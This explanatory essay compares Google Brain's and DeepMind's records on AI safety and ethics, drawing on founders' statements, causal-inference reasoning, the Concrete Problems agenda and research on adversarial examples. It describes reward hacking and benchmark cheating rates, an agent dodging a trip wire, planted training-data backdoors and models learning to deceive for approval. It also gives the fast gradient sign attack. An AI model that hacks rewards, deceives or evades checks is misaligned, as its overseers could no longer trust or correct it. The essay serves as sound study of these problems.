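# Google Brain's Safety and Ethics Record Compared with DeepMind's

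## What were Google Brain and DeepMind, and what was each founded to do?

Google Brain and DeepMind were artificial intelligence research labs, both owned by Google from 2014 to 2023. Google started Brain in California in 2011 as its own deep learning team. Deep learning means training large neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. DeepMind began in London in 2010 as an independent company, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. In April 2023 Google merged the labs to form Google DeepMind and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge.

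DeepMind's founders thought from the beginning that advanced AI could be very dangerous, and they said they wanted to make it safe as well as build it. Google Brain's founders had no such safety mission; they wanted to make neural networks work and then put them to use. Because one company paid for both labs, comparing their records is a rare chance to examine whether a founding safety mission changes what a lab does.

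### Google Brain

Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started Google Brain inside Google X, the company's division for long-shot projects. Dean had been a Google engineer since 1999, Corrado was a Google researcher with a background in neuroscience, and Ng was a Stanford professor. Fortune (2024) credits Dean as one of the people who turned Google's early search engine into a system that could serve billions. He later led the Brain team.

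Google Brain was founded on a technical idea, that neural networks that learn by trial and error, as toddlers do, might develop something like human flexibility. Most computer scientists had found this idea "vaguely disreputable" for much of the field's history, according to *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), a New York Times Magazine article, and Brain spent its early years showing that it worked. In 2012 the team trained a network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognise cats although nobody had labelled any for it. Brain's work on speech recognition brought Android phones close to the accuracy of human transcribers. In 2015 Google gave away TensorFlow, Brain's software for building neural networks, and in 2016 it began moving Google Translate onto a neural system that Brain had developed. Brain's most consequential result came in 2017, when its researchers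 and their colleagues published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Brain grew to employ hundreds of researchers. In *The Google Brain Team*, Dean (2017) counted 27 Brain papers accepted at the field's leading conferences in 2016. A year later, the team listed 62 papers at three of those conferences.

That later count comes from Google Research's *Google Brain Team's Mission*, a 2017 page on which the team gave its purpose as to "make machines intelligent and improve people's lives". Search Engine Roundtable's *The Google Brain Team To Answer Questions On Machine Learning Tomorrow* (2016) recorded Brain using almost the same words to introduce itself on Reddit the year before. On the 2017 page, the team wrote about research freedom, open publication, custom chips and the Google products that used its models, but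 not about risks from AI. The page is good evidence of Brain's purpose, but it was also a recruiting notice that ended with an invitation to apply, so the omission is poor evidence of what individual members worried about.

Brain promised its researchers the freedom to set their own agendas and to decide how closely to engage with Google's products, so individuals mattered a lot there. *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), by a former Brain researcher who blogs as Modern Descartes and whom Google laid off in January 2023, describes Brain's culture as freewheeling and bottom-up, and DeepMind's as top-down. He had worked only at Brain, so his view of DeepMind is an outsider's, but his description of Brain fits the team's own. A lab run that way can do safety research without a safety mission if someone there wants to do it, but the work is at risk if that person leaves.

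### DeepMind

Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in November 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game developer before he turned to neuroscience. He met Legg at University College London, where Legg was a researcher. Legg had finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008.

DeepMind's business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then "use it to solve everything else", as Hassabis recalled in an interview before a Stanford audience (McDowell, 2026). He explained that, to the founders, the first step meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically any intellectual task a person can do. For the second step, he was thinking mainly of science and medicine. He said the investors he pitched were "quite confused".

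DeepMind started with games because they have clear rules and a score. Its researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it receives, and gave the program only the pixels on the screen. The program couldn't win a single point at Pong for months, but eventually it did. Within a few years DeepMind had built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. DeepMind then built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and by 2022 it had released predictions for over 200 million of them. The lab had published more than a thousand papers by 2020.

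Brain was a team within Google, under Dean, while DeepMind sat outside Google proper, as the interviewer for Decoder put it to Hassabis in 2023. DeepMind kept its own name and chief executive and answered to Alphabet, the holding company that Google's founders created in 2015. The labs were never fully separate, though. In 2016, members of Brain told Reddit users that one of their interns had helped shape a core component of AlphaGo, and that Brain had helped DeepMind switch to TensorFlow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA*, the two teams were also working together on diagnosing an eye disease caused by diabetes.

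Hassabis's two steps do not mention safety, and "solve intelligence" on its own is a more ambitious version of Brain's "make machines intelligent". The case that DeepMind had a founding safety mission rests on Legg's public statements while the company was new and on what the founders asked of Google when they sold it, including an ethics board and a promise that the military would never use their technology. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy at the time that AI could serve good or bad ends and that people had to use it responsibly. "I and my cofounders have felt this for a long time," he added.

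### What the founders and leaders thought about the risk

In a written interview in June 2011, when DeepMind was seven months old, Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2028. He put the chance that badly made AI would lead to human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

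However, he thought researchers could not settle the safety question before building AGI. He called this a chicken and egg problem, because nobody yet agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so abstract analysis of its dangers would be shaky. He thought the world should spend much more on the risk, but he also feared that wider alarm might set off an arms race between companies or governments. He took the danger very seriously and was working to build AGI anyway, because he believed people had to understand it better to make it safe. He later led DeepMind's safety work.

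Ng had a similar doubt but reached a different conclusion. In February 2015, after he had left Google for the Chinese search company Baidu, he told an interviewer that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In the full interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said the problem was so far off that "I don't know how to productively work on that." He worried more that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had. He repeated the Mars comparison in a written answer that the Huffington Post republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*.

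One reply to Ng is that a far-off problem can still be worth solving early. The interviewer for the Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked why we wouldn't solve overpopulation now if we could. But this doesn't really address Ng's point that he saw no useful work to do. Dario Amodei, who had worked in the team Ng helped to found, gave a better answer. While at Brain, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning systems, and he then moved to the research company OpenAI. According to his interviewer's summary in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he thought that the research most valuable for long-term safety also helps with today's problems, and that people can work on it in the same way as on any other part of machine learning. If Amodei was right, the case for this research doesn't depend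 much on Ng's timetable.

Dean, who was still running Brain, dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe but accepted AI safety as a research field, at least in the form his own team had just helped to give it. On 11 August 2016, seven weeks after *Concrete Problems* appeared, he told Reddit users that he was "personally not worried about an AI apocalypse", which he considered "a completely made-up fear". He said he was concerned about the lack of diversity among AI researchers and in computer science generally. Bhuiyan (2016) reported both remarks in *The Head of Google's Brain Team Is More Worried About Lack of Diversity*. Information Age reported that Dean also had concerns about "AI safety and policy".

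A year later, on Gigaom's *Voices in AI* (2017), he was asked what a world close to AGI would be like. He said he thought the effects would "almost uniformly be good" and compared the change to the move from farming to industry. He expected systems with fairly broad intelligence in perhaps twenty or thirty years, with wide error bars, which was not very different from Legg's timetable. Both men thought they might live to see such machines, but they disagreed about the consequences.

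Dean's optimism was common at the top of Google. John Giannandrea, then its head of search and AI, said in 2017 that he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse" (Huddleston, 2017, *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'*). Brain's attitude may therefore have been typical of Google, with DeepMind as the exception.

Dean later compared the two labs directly, according to a Georgia Tech student's post on an online forum. After Dean gave a talk at the university, the student asked him whether Google AI was working, as DeepMind was, on getting advanced systems to do what people really want. By the student's account, Dean answered that Google AI did some safety work but focused on nearer-term matters, while DeepMind started from the perspective of very advanced AGI. He was reportedly optimistic that researchers could solve the problems as they went along,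 and appreciated that some people approached the subject from a more "paranoid" perspective. The student gave the talk's title as "Five Exciting Trends in Machine Learning", which matches the notice in Georgia Tech's *Google Research SVP Jeff Dean On-Campus Presentation* (2022), so the exchange took place on 8 March 2022.

This is one student's paraphrase of a conversation, introduced with the word "essentially", and the question had already drawn the contrast with DeepMind. Still, nothing in the answer contradicts what Dean had said on the record in 2016 and 2017, and it's probably a fair guide to how he saw the division of labour.

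### AI safety and AI ethics

"Nearer-term matters" covers a good deal of serious work, much of it called AI ethics. AI ethics research deals with harms to people from AI in use, such as discrimination, unfair data practices and misinformation. AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm, including harm from future systems far more capable than today's.

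The Georgia Tech student gave Dean a stock example from safety research, in which a very powerful system told to get rid of cancer could satisfy the instruction by killing everyone. The researcher has to work out how to specify a goal so that the system pursues what people meant. A typical ethics problem would be a speech recogniser that makes far more mistakes with some accents than with others. In that case, the system and the people it fails already exist, so the researcher can measure the gap in error rates and ask who collected the training data and whom they left out.

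AI safety and AI ethics overlap. A medical model that works in the hospital where engineers trained it but fails in another is a safety problem, and if the second hospital serves poorer patients, it's also an ethics problem. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of *Concrete Problems*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative" and asked for work grounded in real machine learning. That brought safety research closer to the systems that ethics researchers study. But the two fields have had different founders and priorities, and someone who thinks extinction is the main danger will rank a lab's output differently from someone who thinks discrimination is.

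DeepMind's founders came to safety and ethics through their interest in AGI and its dangers. At Brain, Dean put diversity near the top of his stated concerns in 2016, and Google's best-known ethics group developed in the organisation around the lab. Comparing the two labs only on advanced AI research tends to favour DeepMind, and using only fairness research tends to favour Brain.

### Where Google Brain began and ended

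DeepMind was a company with its own legal identity and offices. Brain was a team inside Google Research, a much larger division, so the phrase "the organisation around Brain" is necessarily vague. Outsiders have often used the names Brain and Google Research interchangeably, and Google's own staff also used them loosely. Chris Olah belonged to Brain, and people usually credit Google's share of *Concrete Problems* to Brain, but he signed the announcement "Google Research". The transformer paper likewise lists several of its eight authors under Google Research instead of Google Brain.

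The distinction became even less clear in 2018, when Giannandrea left for Apple, Dean took over all of Google's AI work, and Google Research changed its name to Google AI, as VentureBeat reported that spring. When Dean told the student in 2022 what "Google AI" did about safety, he was speaking for the whole division.

The boundary between Brain and the rest of Google Research matters most for the Ethical AI team, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led until Google parted with them in 2020 and 2021. The team belonged to Google Research more widely, though many accounts call it a Brain team and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, was a senior figure in Brain. Brain therefore shares the credit for the team's research, and the blame for how Google treated its leaders, with the wider division, which Dean was running by then.

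## What can comparing two labs in one company show?

Nobody can observe how DeepMind would have developed in the 2010s if its founders hadn't cared about safety. The usual substitute is a comparator, a similar case that lacks the feature in question. Google Brain is the obvious comparator for DeepMind because it had the same owner but no safety mission.

In *A System of Logic*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called this kind of reasoning the method of difference. It needs two cases that match in every respect except one. Mill imagined two nations with the same resources, people, habits and laws, but with a more protective tariff in one. If one of them turned out richer, that would settle which policy was better for wealth. But he thought nobody would find such a pair. Two nations alike in everything except trade policy "would agree also in that", because policies have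 causes, and whatever led one nation to adopt the tariff could also affect its wealth in other ways.

The founders who gave DeepMind its safety mission also shaped the lab's hiring, research and agreement with Google. So if DeepMind did more safety research than Brain, the mission may have been the cause, or the founders might have done the same work without announcing a mission.

Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines two for each case: Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect of the treatment is Y(1) − Y(0), but an observer sees only one of the two outcomes. If the mission is the treatment, Y(1) could be the share of DeepMind's papers that dealt with safety. Y(0), the share DeepMind would have had without the mission, can't be observed, so Brain's share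 has to stand in for it.

Defining the effect this way requires a clear treatment. The textbook's example of an unclear treatment is a change in body weight. People can lose weight by eating better, exercising or having surgery, and these may have different effects on how long they live. "DeepMind without its safety mission" is similarly unclear, because it could mean a DeepMind without Legg or one whose founders sold it without asking for an ethics board. Removing Legg would probably change the research most, while dropping the conditions of sale would mainly affect oversight.

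The definition also assumes that treating one case doesn't change the outcome for another, which statisticians call no interference. Flu shots violate this assumption, since people whose friends have had the shot are less likely to catch flu even if they haven't had it themselves. *Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes the statistician Donald Rubin's 1986 version, which requires each case's outcome to stay the same whatever treatments the others receive. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), a paper for economists, calls the assumption "in many cases implausible". It's very implausible for two AI labs that shared an owner and whose researchers worked together.

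### Two different counterfactuals

A counterfactual is what would have happened if some fact had been different. People who ask what difference DeepMind made could have either of two counterfactuals in mind. One is a world in which Google bought DeepMind but its founders had no safety mission, which is the right comparison for judging the mission. The other is a world in which Google never owned DeepMind. That comparison is right for judging the whole purchase, including AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the money Google might have spent on something else.

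DeepMind's mission and Google's purchase of the lab could even have had opposite effects on safety. Suppose the mission made DeepMind more careful, but the lab's success pushed Google's rivals to build powerful AI faster. Then the mission would have made the world safer, while the purchase might have made it more dangerous. The effect of the purchase also depends on what would have happened to DeepMind without Google. It might have run out of money, or found another buyer who cared less about safety.

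Brain's record is not an exact answer to either question. A DeepMind without its mission would still have been a London company led by a neuroscientist who wanted to build AGI, which Brain never was. A Google without DeepMind would have had a different Brain, perhaps a bigger one with some of DeepMind's budget. All the evidence about Brain from January 2014 onwards comes from a time when Google owned both labs.

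Brain's record from before Google bought DeepMind doesn't help the comparison much. In a guide to comparing one case with similar ones, the economist Abadie (2021) advises collecting evidence from a long period before the event being studied. Brain had existed for less than three years before the purchase, and machine learning researchers had published little on safety by then.

### Spillover between the labs

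Interference in this comparison would take the form of spillover, meaning the effect of one lab on the other. The labs had joint projects and held regular meetings about healthcare, and Brain's staff seem to have visited DeepMind's headquarters fairly often, as Tom's Hardware reported in 2016. All of this contact concerned engineering and medicine, so it shows that ideas about safety could have spread between the labs, but not that they did.

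If the labs influenced each other, the gap between their records could understate or overstate the mission's effect. DeepMind's example could have made safety research respectable at Brain. Brain's record would then look better than it would have without DeepMind, and the gap would understate the effect. Alternatively, Brain's managers could have left long-term safety to DeepMind, which fits what Jeff Dean reportedly told a student in 2022. Brain would then have done less than it would have done alone, and the gap would overstate the effect. If Brain's safety papers gave DeepMind's researchers ideas, Brain also deserves some of the credit for DeepMind's record.

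Abadie shows how to reason about a bias like this when it's impossible to remove. To estimate what German reunification in 1990 cost the West German economy, Abadie and two colleagues built a stand-in for West Germany from a weighted mix of other rich countries, including Austria. If reunification also hurt Austria, the stand-in was poorer than it should have been, and the true cost to West Germany was at least as large as the estimate. By the same logic, the gap between the labs is a minimum for the mission's effect if DeepMind's only influence on Brain was to encourage safety work, but a maximum if Brain left the subject to DeepMind. Without knowing which happened, a reader can't treat the gap as either.

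A more distant comparator also has drawbacks. Neighbouring countries make good comparators because they face the same economic shocks, but they're also the most likely to be affected by spillovers. Facebook's AI lab was further from DeepMind than Brain was, but it had a different owner, so comparing it with DeepMind can't separate the effect of the mission from the effect of Google's ownership.

### Other differences that could explain a gap

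Differences in who the labs hired could have been enough to produce a gap between their records. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a similar example, in which the better of two kidney stone treatments looks worse in the totals. It succeeded more often on both small stones (93% to 87%) and large stones (73% to 69%), but less often overall (78% to 83%), because most of the patients who got it had large stones, which are harder to treat.

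Likewise, a lab whose founders warn about extinction will probably attract researchers who already worry about it, and those researchers might have written the same papers anywhere. Some of Brain's recruits had started out in art history, journalism or English literature, and one had no degree. Modern Descartes taught himself enough machine learning in about two years to blend in with the researchers there. We can't tell from these backgrounds how much the recruits cared about safety, but such variety makes it unlikely that the two labs attracted the same mix of people. Still, attracting worried people is one way a mission can work, so the effect shouldn't be dismissed entirely as bias.

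A comparison inside Google can only detect what differed between the two labs, so it can't show the effects of rules that covered both. In June 2018, Google published its AI Principles, which set out aims for its AI work and ruled out some uses, including weapons. The principles bound both labs, so any caution they produced should appear in both records and not in the difference between them.

Brain also worked much closer to Google's products. Its research helped to rank search results and direct Google Maps users, according to Vanian (2016), in *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future*. Google's *Meet a few of our machine learning makers* invited readers to try the team's work in Google Photos. Not all of Brain's work was so close to products (Modern Descartes' own team worked on machine learning for smell), but DeepMind was further from them, so it had fewer chances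 to harm users and less commercial pressure to cut corners. A lab that releases very little will look cautious whatever its staff believe. On the other hand, closeness to products could have helped Brain's record on fairness, because engineers who see a product fail for some of its users have an obvious reason to study the problem.

Product work also distorts paper counts. Search Engine Roundtable's *The AMA With Google Brain Team Teaches Us Google Won't Talk About RankBrain* (2016) reports that Dean told Reddit users Brain didn't necessarily publish the details of some research, such as its work on search ranking. If Brain's unpublished research was mostly for products, safety made up a larger share of its papers than of its research as a whole.

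Finally, interest in AI safety was rising across the field around 2015. The Future of Life Institute (2016) described Brain's 2016 safety agenda as part of this trend. It also noted that the agenda came soon after a paper on safely interrupting AI systems, by DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. This timing doesn't show that DeepMind influenced Brain, because Brain's researchers might have published their agenda anyway. If the trend raised interest in safety equally at both labs, it would leave the gap between them unchanged. But DeepMind's founders were already worried about safety before the trend began, so it may well have raised interest more at Brain.

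### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of DeepMind's papers and 2% of Brain's are about safety, a gap of 3 percentage points. All figures in this example are invented. Suppose also that Brain, apart from DeepMind's influence on it, is exactly what DeepMind would have been without its mission. If that influence accounts for 1 of Brain's 2 points, Brain would have reached only 1% by itself, and the mission raised DeepMind's share by 4 points.

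The gain to the world is smaller, because some of DeepMind's safety researchers would have done similar work elsewhere if the lab hadn't existed. If this displacement accounts for 2 of the 4 points, the gain to the world from DeepMind's own papers is 2 points. The extra point at Brain might also be a gain, but it's a share of a different lab's papers, so we can't simply add it to those 2 points.

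The answer depends heavily on the assumption about spillover. In each row of this table, the labs publish the same papers and displacement is 2 points.

| Invented case | Brain's share without DeepMind | Effect of the mission | Gain after displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 2% | 3 points | 1 point |
| DeepMind encouraged Brain | 1% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Brain left safety to DeepMind | 3% | 2 points | None |

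Governments make the same subtraction when they judge public spending. The *Additionality Guide* (2014) from HCA, England's housing and regeneration agency, counts only the net changes "over and above what would take place anyway".

No one knows how large displacement is in AI safety. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers charity 80,000 Hours supposed that 50% of a person's apparent impact is real. This was only an illustration, because it's very hard to know what would have happened if someone hadn't taken a job. The employer might have found nobody else at the same salary, or only somebody worse.

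*Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that candidates who care a lot about doing good would probably do something valuable even if they didn't get the job, and that this is a reason against hiring them. If that's right, displacement should be especially high at a lab with a safety mission, because its recruits are the people most likely to have worked on safety anyway. But until about 2015 few places would pay them to do it, so DeepMind's early safety work probably involved less displacement than its later work.

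### Three explanations and what they predict

If the records differ, one possible explanation is that DeepMind's founders built a lab that behaved differently because their mission was to make AI safe. Another is that Google made all the important decisions, and the labs could differ only where Google didn't object. A third is that individuals mattered more than either lab, and a few determined researchers and managers account for most of what each lab did. These explanations lead to different expectations about the labs' research, treatment of critics, oversight and releases.

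| If this is right | Research | Treatment of critics | Oversight | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mission mattered | DeepMind does more safety work and keeps it going when staff leave | DeepMind's managers put up with criticism that managers around Brain punish | DeepMind gets outside checks with real power | DeepMind holds back systems that Brain would release |
| The parent company decided | Both labs' priorities shift together when Google's do | Critics of either lab fare badly once they threaten Google's business | No check lasts if it limits Google's control | Both labs speed up when Google faces a strong competitor |
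| Individuals mattered most | Safety work starts and stops with particular people at either lab | The outcome depends on which managers are involved | Checks last while their supporters have influence | Decisions vary between teams in the same lab |

Some of these predictions are more useful than others, and the cases in which Google gave something up for safety or ethics should count most. Safety papers cost little for a company of Google's size and are good for its reputation, so Google might let DeepMind publish more of them than Brain. A large gap in research is therefore weak evidence against the view that the parent company decided. If Google had allowed an outside board to block a profitable product, that would be much harder for this view to explain.

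Departures are the best test of how much individuals mattered. If safety research collapsed at Brain after a few people left but survived similar losses at DeepMind, that would favour DeepMind's mission as the explanation. The test works only for staff below the founders. Hassabis and Legg both stayed at DeepMind until the merger, so the lab never had its mission without the people most responsible for it.

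The explanations could also all be partly true. Mill argued that a nation's prosperity need not have a single cause, and there's no reason to expect one for a lab's behaviour either. He thought comparing societies was useful mainly for checking conclusions reached by reasoning about human motives. So for these labs, direct evidence of who made a decision and why, such as a contract or an internal email, can be more useful than the size of a gap between them.

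## How much AI safety research did Google Brain do, and did it last?

Google Brain's best-known work on AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published on 22 June 2016. It described five ways in which a machine learning system could do unintended harm, and proposed experiments on each. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Brain. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI.

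"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called these harms accidents and sorted them by where the design goes wrong. A machine learning system usually has an objective function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and training adjusts the system to raise that score. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong formula, which can lead to side effects or reward hacking. Sometimes the designer can recognise good behaviour but it isn't practical to check it often, a problem called scalable oversight. Sometimes the formula is right but the system has learned too little, or from the wrong data. It may then do harm while it explores, or when it moves to a setting unlike the one it trained in.

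### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

The authors illustrated all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room can cause harmful side effects. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over if that saves any time, because the reward doesn't account for vases. The designer can take points away for broken vases, but an office also has sockets, walls and countless other things to damage. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests a general penalty for disturbing the environment, but such a penalty is hard to write. If it measures how far the room has changed from its starting state, the robot will also resist changes that other people make. If it compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, somebody has to define "nothing", and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying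 a heavy box can do harm. If it penalises the robot's power over its surroundings, the robot might smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

**Reward hacking.** A robot rewarded for not seeing any mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up can make more mess to clean. A designer might notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using it, but the robot can then pour the bottle down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also described a real case, in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit that kept time produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The paper suggested several partial remedies, such as capping the reward or leaving a deliberate loophole as a trip wire to alert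 the designers when a system exploits it. Rates of reward hacking now vary widely between models. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that went live in December 2026, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and those on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

**Scalable oversight.** The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that somebody has dropped. Asking people about every object would take too much of their time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small share of attempts, perhaps a random 10%, and have to work out the rest. Such a robot might learn that visible dirt is an easy to check and fairly reliable sign of whether people will be satisfied. It would also have a reason not to sweep dirt under the rug, because doing so would make visible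 dirt useless for predicting the real reward.

**Safe exploration.** A robot has to try new things in order to learn, but some of them are dangerous. A cleaning robot may benefit from trying different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common methods of exploration, such as choosing some actions at random, ignore this danger. Engineers can often program a robot to avoid specific dangers, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works if only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied of its five problems and mostly reviews other people's solutions, such as exploring in simulation first.

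**Distributional shift** is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash the office pet with soap. Machine learning systems often perform badly on unfamiliar inputs while remaining confident, so users get no warning. One statistical remedy weights each training example x by p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is how common such examples were in training and p\* is how common they are in the new setting. Suppose carpets made up 5% of the training images but make up 50% of the images in the office. Each carpet image would then count ten times. This method assumes that the right response to a given input is the same in both settings, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described that assumption as untestable. The weights also become unreliable when the two settings are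 very different.

None of this solved the problems. The paper was an agenda, and its value depended on somebody carrying out the experiments.

### Why the authors set superintelligence aside

Much of the public discussion of AI accidents before 2016 was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme cases, and that starting from them led to imprecise speculation. They preferred to treat the risk as practical problems in existing machine learning, which they expected to matter more as systems grew more capable. Olah, announcing the paper for Google, called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

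In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Amodei explained how he came to the subject. He had worked on speech recognisers that were almost as good as people on clear American speech but terrible on accents or background noise. While he was at Google, its photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. When he looked for research on failures like these, he found it scattered across largely unrelated papers, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning and warned about machines smarter than people. He found their work thought-provoking but wanted problems he could test on a real system, so that he could see which part of a worry was justified, change something and test again.

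According to Amodei, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had spoken out against long-term fears about AI, responded to the paper by telling a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, since they couldn't see how anyone would work on the problem. He said people who worried about superintelligence also liked the paper, although it concentrated on nearer-term problems. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were roughly what would happen if side effects or reward hacking occurred in a system more powerful than humans.

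I would be too quick to conclude that nothing is lost this way.

Researchers who choose problems they can already test may miss faults that only appear in more capable systems. The paper mentions one such fault in its section on trip wires, where it concedes that a capable enough agent might notice the trap, avoid it and do harm in some less obvious way. But it doesn't include deception among its five problems.

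Brain's leaders seem to have supported the work. Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado discussed it with the authors or commented on it, and the authors thanked the Brain team for "encouraging us to publish this work". They also thanked Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind for detailed feedback, which is direct evidence that ideas about safety passed between the labs.

### Where the Brain authors went

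By 31 August 2016, ten weeks after the paper came out, Amodei had moved to OpenAI. He told an interviewer that he and his co-authors planned to follow up their agenda with papers on real systems. He was now doing that work at OpenAI instead of Brain, but said he and his colleagues would keep collaborating with Google.

Olah stayed longer, working mainly on interpretability, before he too went to OpenAI. In 2021 he and Amodei were among the co-founders of Anthropic. Brain had lost two of the field's most influential safety researchers after giving them the time and freedom to write their agenda.

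### Adversarial examples

Google's researchers had a longer record on a different problem, which they began studying before Google owned DeepMind. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013) showed that a network could misclassify a picture after a change so slight that people could hardly see it. The paper called such pictures adversarial examples. Three of its seven authors worked at Google.

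The researchers took an image that the network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change to the image that would make the network assign that label. They could only find an approximate solution, but it was good enough to fool every network they studied on every image they tried. In one set of pictures, the network labelled all the altered images as ostriches. The researchers also tested the network that had learned to recognise cats when Brain trained it on YouTube images. They added a car detector to it, and small changes to photos of cars stopped it from recognising the cars.

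When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although those had been changed far less. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on a separate set of images, so the fault wasn't specific to one training run.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster way to make them. All three authors were at Google. Their fast gradient sign method calculates the change to an image as

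η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J measures how wrong the network's answer is, θ is the network's parameters, x is the image and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would increase or reduce the error. The sign function keeps only the direction, and ε sets the size of the step. Every pixel therefore changes by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction increases the error.

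Goodfellow and colleagues thought this worked because neural networks behave much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If an image has n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the attack can move the total by ε × m × n. Take 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007. No input moves by more than 0.007, but the total moves by 10.5. (The weight and the number of inputs are only for illustration, but 0.007 is the value the researchers used to change a network's classification of a photo.)

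With a larger ε of 0.25, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When the researchers trained a network on a mixture of normal and adversarial images, the error rate on adversarial examples fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise barely helped. The improved network was still 81.4% confident, on average, when it misclassified an adversarial example.

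The linear explanation has not held up as well as the attack. It assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in a region where the network behaves as a single linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported tests in which the two images lay in different linear regions and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Researchers were still studying networks' vulnerability to adversarial images more than twelve years after its discovery, in work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

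Whether this work counts as AI safety research depends on the definition. Szegedy and colleagues presented adversarial examples as a puzzle about how networks learn, and Goodfellow and colleagues were also interested in using them to make networks more accurate on normal images. *Concrete Problems* listed attacks by "a malicious adversary" under security, which it treated as a related subject, but it also connected them directly with reward hacking. If a neural network scores an agent's performance, the agent may find situations that the network wrongly rates as excellent, much as an attacker finds a picture that a network mislabels as an ostrich.

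### A new list of problems in 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 agenda after "five years of hindsight". Nicholas Carlini, who worked at Brain, was the only one of its four authors from Google. Steinhardt and Schulman, two of the 2016 paper's outside authors, also worked on the new paper, but none of the three 2016 authors from Brain did.

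The new paper treated adversarial examples as a safety problem. Its first area, robustness, covered deliberate attacks and rare events, such as a self-driving car meeting a stop sign on somebody's shirt. Carlini specialised in adversarial examples, and the paper cited his work when it said that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks. It also said that researchers had concentrated too much on changes too small to see. Somebody who wants to get malware past a detector doesn't care whether it resembles a harmless program, and somebody trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate the picture. By that standard, the research Google's staff had started was important but rather narrow.

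Monitoring, the second area, includes finding abilities or faults that a model's makers don't know about. For example, an attacker might plant a back door in a face recognition system so that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Carlini and a colleague had studied how an attacker could do this by adding a few doctored images to the training data. The paper also warned that models could acquire abilities nobody had planned, as GPT-3 had with arithmetic, and that an advanced system might learn to deceive people because this won their approval.

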